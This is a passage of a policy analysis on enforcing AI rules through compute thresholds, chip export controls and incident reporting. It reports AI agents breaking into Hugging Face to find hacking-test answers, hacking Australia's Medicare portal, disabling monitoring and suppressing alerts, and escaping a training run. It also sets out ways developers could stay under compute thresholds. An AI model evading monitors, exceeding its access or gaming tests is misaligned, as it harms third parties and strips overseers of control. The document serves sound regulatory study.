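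Mobile World Live reported that the Biden administration's Commerce Department had drafted a rule that would require US cloud companies to tell the government about certain overseas AI developers using their servers.

Cloud companies can hardly overlook a large training run. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, the customer would owe $140 million, and no cloud company extends that much credit to a customer it doesn't know. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million. The cloud company collects much of what a regulator would want to know when it signs the contract and checks that the customer can pay.

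These checks have gaps. The largest developers own data centres, so a company such as Google would be checking itself. Cloud companies may also hesitate to report their best customers, especially those they have invested in, as Microsoft has in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have in Anthropic. A customer could also try to hide by renting through several shell companies, and the cloud company would have to find out who controls each one.

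The Commission would also have trouble getting the records directly from cloud companies. Article 91 applies to providers of models, and a company that only rents out servers is not one. The Commission can ask the developer for its cloud bills, but then the evidence again comes from the company under investigation.

### Split runs and capacity abroad

A developer can divide training into stages, between buildings or between cloud companies.

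A company might have avoided the BIS proposal, which applied to any training run above 10^26 operations, by dividing training into stages. If it used 7 × 10^25 operations for the first stage and 5 × 10^25 for the second, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26, but each stage would be below the threshold. BIS's definition of training included later stages such as fine-tuning, but the proposal didn't say whether to add their operations to those of the first stage. The EU threshold is cumulative, so dividing training into stages wouldn't avoid it.

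A company could have avoided a cluster report by dividing its hardware between buildings. If it had 60,000 H100s in each of two buildings, joined by a link slower than 300 gigabits a second, the buildings would have counted as separate clusters. Measured at 16-bit precision, neither would have been reportable, even though the company had 120,000 chips in total. It would still have had to report a training run above 10^26 operations that used both buildings.

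If the developer instead rents half its chips from one cloud company and half from another, each company sees a run half the true size. An authority could add the halves, but only if both companies report to it and identify the customer the same way.

The BIS proposal covered American companies, including their foreign branches, so one that rented servers in Malaysia would still have had to report its training run. The Malaysian owner of the servers would not have had to report the cluster. A subsidiary incorporated in Malaysia might also have avoided reporting, because the definition covered entities organised under American law.

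The EU's duty applies to a provider that puts its model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. But if the training took place outside the EU, the Commission may have no power to demand the electricity and cloud records held there.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

Thresholds based on training compute rest on the assumption that developers make models more capable mainly by training them on more data with more chips. This was largely true of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. But in early 2025 Caputo reported that several leading companies were disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs, possibly because good training text was running short, and that progress was coming increasingly from "reasoning" models. Developers train these partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives rewards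 for succeeding. The models also use more computing power for each answer.

Under a recital to the EU's AI Act, cumulative training compute includes all the computing power that a developer uses to improve a model's capabilities before release. The recital names fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data as examples. Reinforcement learning fits that description, so Caputo seems too pessimistic in thinking that the Act's phrase might have to be "stretched quite far" to cover it.

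Measuring the compute is a bigger problem, because most of the compute in reinforcement learning can go into generating attempts that the developer discards. Suppose a model generates ten attempts for each one the developer trains on. Generating all ten takes about 20 operations per parameter for each token in a single attempt (2 × 10), and training on the chosen one takes about 6. A developer that counts only the training might report 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, but counting the attempts as well brings the total to 2.6 × 10^25. The second figure looks right under the recital, but a company could report the first in good faith.

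The machines that produce the attempts also don't need very fast links to each other, so a developer can spread them over several sites, none of which would have met BIS's definition of a cluster.

Computing power used after release doesn't count towards any of these thresholds. A developer can make an existing model more capable by letting it reason for longer or by choosing the best of its many attempts at a problem. In Ansari's example, an ability takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away, but perhaps only 10^24, a tenth of the EU threshold, in one that works much longer on each answer. The paper also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe three other ways to stay below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models and expanding an existing one.

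An authority could ask for data on inference too. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, and found that the basic technology for 15 was already in commercial use. That finding applies only if the company running the model cooperates, and none of the 20 was adequate against a capable state. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and a second person checked only seven of them. Inference records also reveal more about people than training records, which contain company secrets. A log of queries may include a patient's questions about an illness.

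### Choosing whom to inspect

Training compute is only loosely linked to danger. Sara Hooker, whose work Ansari cites, argues that the relationship is neither stable nor consistent, so a model with more training compute may be less dangerous than one with less. The 2023 order already allowed for this by setting the threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. A hundred H100s could reach that in about a month, for roughly $140,000 at the rental price used above. Customer checks designed to find $140 million training runs would probably miss a run that small.

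Compute data is even less informative about safety duties. Two developers that each use 5 × 10^25 FLOP can file identical compute reports even if one tests its model for months and the other skips the risk assessment. The Commission also couldn't have learned from such a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had escaped, because the agents were running on existing models and the escapes required no further training.

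Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept this. They say the data is for choosing whom to inspect, and that regulators can then use evaluations, documents and incident reports to determine whether a company broke the law. Ansari, who wants much more attention to inference, still calls training thresholds a useful pre-screen. Caputo credits them with directing regulation at large companies and away from ordinary users.

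This is a good argument when a regulator has few staff. BIS expected at most 15 companies to report, and those planning a large run would have told it up to six months ahead, giving it time to find specialists and agree on access. A compute report can also reveal a large model that a company never releases, or a developer the regulator didn't know about. The benefit is smaller for companies such as OpenAI, which regulators already know to watch.

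The argument also depends on what companies above the threshold have to do. Under the BIS proposal, a company wrongly caught by the threshold would have had to answer some questions. In the EU, it takes on the safety duties for models with systemic risk unless it persuades the Commission that its model is an exception. A badly placed threshold therefore burdens European start-ups more, and more of them can afford to reach it as computing power gets cheaper.

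American politicians are having a similar dispute over a draft federal bill from Anthropic. The investor David Sacks said a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The computing time for a training run of that size costs $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can already afford.

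One remedy is to combine a compute threshold with a financial one. The framework Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover only developers that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This would spare most start-ups but also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

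A regulator that uses a compute threshold to decide which developers to inspect should probably reserve a few inspections for those just below it. These would include companies that left reinforcement learning out of their compute totals and companies that designed their training to avoid the duty.

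## What has chip export enforcement shown about tracking compute?

BIS comes closer than any other agency to doing what an AI regulator would have to do with compute data. To enforce export controls on advanced AI chips, it has to track the chips and punish companies that send them to forbidden buyers. It has won settlements of up to $252 million from companies in the chip industry, in cases that depended largely on what the companies' own staff knew. But it inspects very few shipments, and its best-known smuggling investigation, into the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, had led to no announced charges after about two years.

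### How BIS follows a chip

An exporter that needs a licence to sell a chip applies to BIS, which reviews the application with the Defense, Energy and State departments. An approved licence gives investigators a record of who may buy what. For example, a House committee chairman released records in November showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. They included 150,000 for Tencent, and none had shipped by then (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Nobody has a comparable count of smuggled chips.

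Many sales left no such record. BIS did not require licences for high-end AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil until 19 November 2026, and it exempted US-based companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so a shipment from there to Malaysia may never go through US customs.

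BIS also sends officers abroad for end-use checks. Before a shipment, they can check that the buyer is genuine. Afterwards, they can visit the buyer to see whether the goods are still there and being used as declared. Analysts use shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to choose whom to visit. If an officer finds a violation or can't complete the check, BIS is supposed to put the buyer on a watch list.

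BIS can put a company on its Entity List. Exporters then need a licence to supply that company, and they usually don't get one. BIS can also fine a company for a civil violation without proving intent, whereas the European Commission has to show at least negligence to impose a fine under the AI Act. The Justice Department prosecutes criminal cases. A company can report its own violation, which is called a voluntary self-disclosure, in the hope of lighter treatment.

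The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported in its *Annual Report to Congress* that it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. It also reported 53 completed civil enforcement actions and 65 criminal convictions resulting from its investigations that year. These figures cover everything BIS controls, not just chips, and the people convicted include gun smugglers and a man who sent aircraft parts to Venezuela.

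### Staff and money

BIS has grown since 2013, but not steadily. US fiscal years start on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

| Date | BIS's capacity |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2013 | 403 funded positions |
| Fiscal 2024 | 585 funded positions, $191 million |
| Mid-2025 | 12 overseas control officers, about 150 criminal investigators |
| Fiscal 2026 | About $235 million, after a request for $303 million |
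| Fiscal 2027, requested | $450 million, 1,077 positions, more than 65 overseas officers |
| Fiscal 2027, Senate committee draft | $414.2 million |

The first two position counts come from *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needed and had last made a bureau-wide staffing plan in 2016. Commerce agreed with GAO's recommendations but told GAO in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond further.

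For fiscal 2026, Congress granted $44 million of the $112 million increase BIS requested. Accounts of its fiscal 2027 request differ on staffing. *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase For FY 2027* (Easterling, 2026) describes 1,077 additional employees, but the new posts it lists add up to only 465. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* gives 1,077 without calling them additional, so that is almost certainly the total number of employees. The $414.2 million figure comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The bill's text was still a committee draft on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year it would fund.

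Funded positions can also go unfilled. BIS had lost 101 employees, or 19% of its staff, since 2024, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation published in Transport Topics. That implies a staff of about 430 in early 2026, not far above the number of positions it had in 2013. Turnover among the people who write rules and review licences was nearly 20%. BIS has since been hiring, mostly for enforcement.

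Chip companies say licensing has slowed down. BIS's average for all licences rose from 38 days in fiscal 2023 to 60 in 2024 and 62 in 2025, which suggests that much of the slowdown came before the departures. The companies' trade association found that its members waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, but that figure covers only licences to export to allies, so it can't be compared directly with BIS's averages.

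Investigators are overloaded too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* reports an average of 23 cases per field agent, compared with 6 to 10 for agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security. The bureau also had only 33 technical staff to tell those agents whether an item had needed a licence and to testify in court.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that enforcement agents bring in 3 to 10 times their cost in fines each year, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, but actual penalties have been much less regular. BIS has about 150 investigators, and its total penalties came to roughly $107,000 per investigator in 2024 and $2.2 million in 2025. One settlement, with the chip-design software company Cadence, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties in 2025. A legislature that expects an AI regulator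 to fund itself through fines would be relying on a settlement that large every year.

### Few checks, large shipments

In fiscal 2024, BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check after shipment, or about one in 10,000. The figures come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) and cover all goods, not just chips.

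The auditors found that BIS had also lost track of some of these checks. Of 642 checks selected over five years, 99 were still open in its case system, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, nobody had put the Chinese parties on the watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, because the software can't alert a supervisor to an overdue check. Preventing this would have taken few resources, and adding overseas officers wouldn't have been enough to fix it.

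Checks inside China are also in the wrong place to catch most chip smuggling. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*) that smugglers usually use a shell company to import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, then relabel them and send them on to China. The shell company then disappears. Some shipments contain a handful of chips and others 10,000.

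Few estimates of total chip diversion have been published. According to Transformer, the Financial Times found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. Nvidia calls the diversion that authorities and journalists have uncovered "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing power China already has.

At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, $1 billion buys about 33,000 chips, which would fit into four of Grunewald's larger shipments. If BIS picked shipments at random, at the rate it used for China, it would have about a 0.04% chance of checking at least one of the four. BIS doesn't pick at random, but even if good intelligence made these shipments 100 times as likely to be chosen, the chance would be about 4%.

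Hiring more officers would help a little. Overseas officers carried out about 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025, roughly 135 each if there were 12 officers all year. At that pace, 65 officers could do about 8,800 checks, but BIS would still depend mostly on good leads.

### Megaspeed and Super Micro

In 2024, US authorities began investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted AI chips to China. The company says it complies with US export controls. The authorities do not appear to have said publicly what first made them suspicious.

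In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), which relays a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments.

The Justice Department took over the case from the Commerce Department in late 2025. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents had been investigating for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the handover came after that contact. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the case, but nobody has established that it did.

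BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, weeks after press reports about a former Megaspeed executive's relationship with Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia had imposed its own ban 17 months earlier. Senator Pete Ricketts said Commerce still had to explain why the listing took so long, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

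One of the six is Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The Financial Times reported that Apex had lent Megaspeed money in 2024 and that a Malaysian company, Speedmatrix, had pledged its entire business as collateral. Speedmatrix had about $2.14 billion in assets, according to company filings cited in *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. Investigators can use filings like these to decide whose records to request next, though a loan is not evidence of smuggling.

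The listing's likely effect is unclear. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argued that it would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's processors because BIS had left out a designation that would extend the listing to chips made abroad. Tom's Hardware disagreed, because a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips worldwide and the listing makes BIS likely to refuse a licence.

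In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro's servers to China through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. One of the three, Yih-Shyan Liaw, was a co-founder and director of the company. If the allegations are true, a regulator that relied on the seller to vet its customers would have been relying on a company whose own director was involved in the smuggling.

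### Evidence from company files

BIS's completed cases against companies were easier to document because they kept records of what they sold and what their employees knew. Cadence had a Chinese customer that BIS said was an alias for a military university on the Entity List. Cadence's lawyers noticed warning signs and worked to drop the customer, but the company kept exporting to an associated business. In 2025 it admitted 61 violations, pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and paid $140 million in total, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The lawyers' warning made it much harder for Cadence to claim ignorance about its later sales.

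Bosch, the German engineering company, disclosed that it had supplied Huawei without the licences it needed under a 2020 rule on products made abroad with American technology. Its small export-control team had failed to cope with the rule. In June 2026, Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million. The Justice Department declined to pursue criminal charges, citing the disclosure and Bosch's cooperation.

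Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing machines, paid a $252 million fine in February 2026 for sales to a customer on the Entity List. It had moved some assembly to South Korea to keep the customer, and its compliance staff had used the wrong legal test to decide that the machines no longer counted as American. The fine was the legal maximum, twice the value of the sales. If a company makes a 20% profit on a sale and risks a fine of twice the sale price, breaking the law loses money on average once the chance that regulators detect and prove the violation exceeds 10%. California's $1 million cap on fines doesn't increase with the size of the deal.

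None of these three companies relied on disappearing to make money. An AI developer is more like Bosch than a shell company in Malaysia, so a regulator could expect it to have documents, a legal department and an office that is still there a year later.

### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for tracking location or monitoring inventory. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, as of early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed.

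One method uses the time a signal takes to travel. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

maximum distance in km = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds. But a slow reply doesn't prove that somebody has moved the chip, because a busy network can also delay it. A chip that never replies may be in China, but it may also be in storage or broken.

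Gregory Dunlap, who ran BIS's Los Angeles office until May 2025 and now works for a law firm, expects many false alarms among the reports companies send. He told Export Compliance Daily that BIS would have to investigate each one (*Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement*). He preferred better paperwork and more end-use checks.

His objection is serious for an agency with so few investigators. If a million chips abroad were each checked once a month and 0.1% of checks failed by mistake, BIS would receive 12,000 false alarms a year, or 80 per investigator. But BIS wouldn't need to pursue them all, because most network faults would clear up, while 10,000 chips smuggled out of a data centre would fail their checks together and keep failing. If chipmakers repeated each failed check for a week and that eliminated 95% of the false alarms, each investigator would have four a year.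 Small thefts would still be hard to tell from ordinary faults.

The industry's position has changed. In March 2026 its trade association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements new, unproven and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its own tracking tool for Commerce Department audits, and that the tool already covers more than 100,000 processors.

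Infobae reports that the bill would also accept site inspections or sworn statements from companies. A sworn statement would be one more company claim for BIS to check, though a false one might be easier to punish. Tracking also wouldn't let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter system next year, in which an advanced chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

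### Training at home

When BIS finds a restricted chip in China without a licence, the chip's location is strong evidence that somebody broke the law. A chip in a Texas data centre is there legally, so an AI regulator has to know what it computed, for whom and for how long, which the regulator can't learn from a location check.

BIS now faces a version of this problem abroad. Chinese developers have been renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, so the chips stay where they are authorised to be. In November, Commerce issued a rule to restrict this, and the proposed Remote Access Security Act would give it explicit authority over such rentals, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. To enforce the rule, BIS will need customer records and a way to tell training runs from other work. That experience will probably be more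 useful to AI regulators than anything BIS has learned about smuggling.

Tracking compute should be easier in some ways inside the United States than abroad. Large data centres don't move, their owners have little reason to hide legally bought chips, and American officials can visit the sites without a foreign government's permission. But domestic training involves no border where officials can stop a shipment and no licence that fixes the buyer and quantity in advance. A notice filed before training could partly replace the licence if it named the data centre, the number of chips and the planned dates. Investigators could then compare the notice with the cloud bills, as BIS compares a licence with what its officers find in the warehouse.

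## Do incident reports lead to enforcement?

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a penalty based on an incident report from a developer of advanced AI models. California had sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, but the state relied on older laws and acted after Hugging Face had made the attack public. Australia's government learned from an OpenAI email that one of the company's agents had broken into its Medicare statistics portal, but no AI law required OpenAI to send that email.

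### Reporting duties and deadlines

Most reporting duties apply only after harm has occurred. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared incident definitions and found that the EU AI Act's "serious incident" leaves out near misses. California's SB 53 has four categories of "critical safety incident", and three of them require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the state later adopted California's definition.

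| Rule | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Recipient | Can the authority use the report against the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | Yes, no immunity clause |
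| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | The same | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities | Yes, no immunity clause |
| EU Code of Practice (models with systemic risk) | The same, with serious cybersecurity breaches listed separately | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | AI Office | Yes, a voluntary code cannot override the Act |
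| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for 24-hour reports | Yes, no immunity clause |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | California's definition | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No known immunity clause |

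California exempts these reports from public-records requests. That keeps them from journalists and competitors, but the attorney general can still use them.

The Code's deadlines run from the day a provider learns that its model was involved. A provider with poor monitoring can therefore report an incident later than one that notices it immediately.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and later recovered a record of about 17,600 actions that OpenAI's agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Its investigators think the agents were looking for the answers to a hacking test instead of solving it. OpenAI says it realised it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later, according to the California Attorney General's Office's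 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

The AI Act may not have required a report. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, so the Commission would struggle to call this serious harm to property. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer because it names cyberattacks. OpenAI reported to the AI Office, but the date doesn't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether it met the five-day deadline.

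Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. Nobody was killed or injured, which rules out the categories that require physical harm. A prosecutor could try the deception category, since the agents were taking a hacking test, not a test of whether they would deceive OpenAI. But the state would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

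A later episode fits the deception category better. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this by deceiving OpenAI, the question would remain how much it raised the risk of a catastrophe.

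State officials responded to the break-in within weeks. In August, a coalition of 15 states called on OpenAI to be more transparent (City & State PA, 2026), and California opened a formal investigation. California subpoenaed the company at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, which would violate California's Unfair Competition Law, and that its testing is a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had made 27 of these incidents public by then. IBTimes UK notes that the larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks.

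Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The state is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. But the suit also alleges misleading statements, and California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication as a separate violation. A million of them would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he calls risky, and he wants a judge to order it to change how it tests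 models. The order on testing could matter more than the fines, because SB 53 gives no state official the power to demand a particular safeguard.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote at the governor's request, had argued that existing authorities could often act on risks uncovered by incident reports without new powers specific to AI. Bonta's suit, which relies on older laws, will test that argument, although his information came from public disclosures and his own questions to the company rather than incident reports.

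OpenAI has since asked California to expand SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The expanded law would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face. But the passage Engadget quotes doesn't mention requiring developers to report what they find to the state.

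### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was the first to find out about the Australian break-in, nearly two months after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

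OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia's address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. The agency's staff began validating the report after the weekend and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator nine days after the email.

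| Stage | Approximate length | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's discovery | 54 days | Better monitoring by the developer |
| From the discovery to the email | 29 days | A reporting deadline |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | A staffed inbox and a rule for escalating reports |

With a five-day deadline like the Code's, the email would have arrived about 24 days earlier. The deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently didn't know there was anything to report.

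Australia had no law requiring AI developers to report an incident like this. Its privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information they hold, but the portal belonged to the government and OpenAI had found no sign that the agent had accessed personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. He also said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

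The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review. Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime (Associated Press, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). Charging the company could be difficult, because prosecutors usually have to prove what a person or company intended or knew, and the agent broke in without anyone at OpenAI asking it to. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027. By early December, there were no reports of a charge or a fine.

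The break-in may still contribute to a penalty in another country. In his complaint, Bonta argues that a list of incidents shows a pattern, and the list includes attacks on foreign government databases that hold health information.

### Working through a report

An authority first has to sort false alarms from real incidents and decide which ones are urgent. Suppose six developers each reported 80 incidents a year. At half a day each, sorting the 480 reports would take 240 working days, slightly more than one person works in a year. If a full investigation took 60 working days, the authority would need about 130 people to investigate every report within a year, but fewer than three to investigate the ten most serious. The AI Office could staff the second option, but it would work only if the people sorting the reports correctly identified the most serious incidents.

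After an attack by an AI agent, regulators need to know whether the agent is still active, whether other victims are unaware of the attack and whether anyone is about to delete the evidence. One of the European Commission's draft templates asks for a product's EU database number, its serial or batch number and its software version. Those questions suit a medical device but are less helpful when hundreds of agents are running on an experimental model that has never been on sale. Sidhu and colleagues also found no standard way of classifying AI incidents, so two companies might rate the same break-in differently.

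An authority should ask the company to preserve its logs the day the report arrives, even if the authority doesn't yet know which ones matter. OpenAI could discover the Medicare break-in in August only because it still had logs from June, which it would have lost if it deleted logs after 30 days.

Besides a record of the agent's actions, investigators need records of its safeguards, changes to its permissions and how people approved or escalated decisions, according to Sidhu and colleagues. These can show whether poor management contributed to the incident. They warn that current methods of storing what groups of agents remember may not let investigators trace an incident. Logs can also contain users' private information, and removing names doesn't always keep users anonymous.

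The Commission first asks what went wrong and what the likely cause was, and leaves the definitive cause for a final report. This makes sense because early reports are due within a few days and can't be expected to explain much. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows.

A framework by Ezell and colleagues divides the causes of agent incidents into three groups: the system itself (such as its training data), its circumstances (such as the tools it could use), and its errors (such as misreading a request). In the Medicare case, the agent lacked the usual safeguards, the portal had a vulnerability, and the agent kept trying after another institute had refused it data. Only the missing safeguards point clearly to a decision by OpenAI. To build a legal case on the missing safeguards, an investigator would have to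 find out who removed them and what that person knew about the risk.

The cause can also be how people responded to a warning. On 20 September an agent escaped during an OpenAI training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. An authority that asked only when OpenAI detected the escape would have missed this delay, which was the more serious failure.

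A single escape may be bad luck, but the same weakness in ten reports suggests that the company isn't fixing it. To spot such patterns, an authority needs consistent categories and a rule for counting incidents. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. Without a rule, one company could truthfully report hundreds of agents attacking the same target as one incident, while a competitor reported each agent separately.

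An authority can also compare lists from different sources to estimate how many incidents it hasn't heard about. The usual formula is:

estimated total = (incidents on list A × incidents on list B) ÷ incidents on both lists

Suppose a company reports 40 incidents, outsiders report 12, and 8 are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 12 ÷ 8, or 60, so the company has probably left out about 20. The formula assumes the lists are independent. If outsiders mostly notice spectacular attacks that the company would have reported anyway, the true number of missing incidents is higher.

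Outside reports matter even when companies monitor their systems carefully. A study of generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public as well as from developers, so a victim like Hugging Face could file one. But the office's annual summaries, which begin in 2027, will cover only critical safety incidents, so they may miss a pattern of escapes if most escapes fall outside that definition.

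### The dispute over immunity

Bonta's complaint relies heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures, including the count of 80 incidents, the October report on disabled monitoring and a research paper in which more capable models were harder to supervise. A lawyer at another laboratory could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer. This is the main argument for protecting companies that report.

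The best-known precedent comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots had reason not to report their own mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them.

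The FAA also agreed to waive penalties for pilots who report within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and pilots don't qualify if the FAA has found them in violation during the previous five years. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

In 2001, a Danish law made reports by air traffic controllers confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 in the previous year to about 980. The law changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from immunity alone, but fear of punishment very likely kept some controllers from reporting before.

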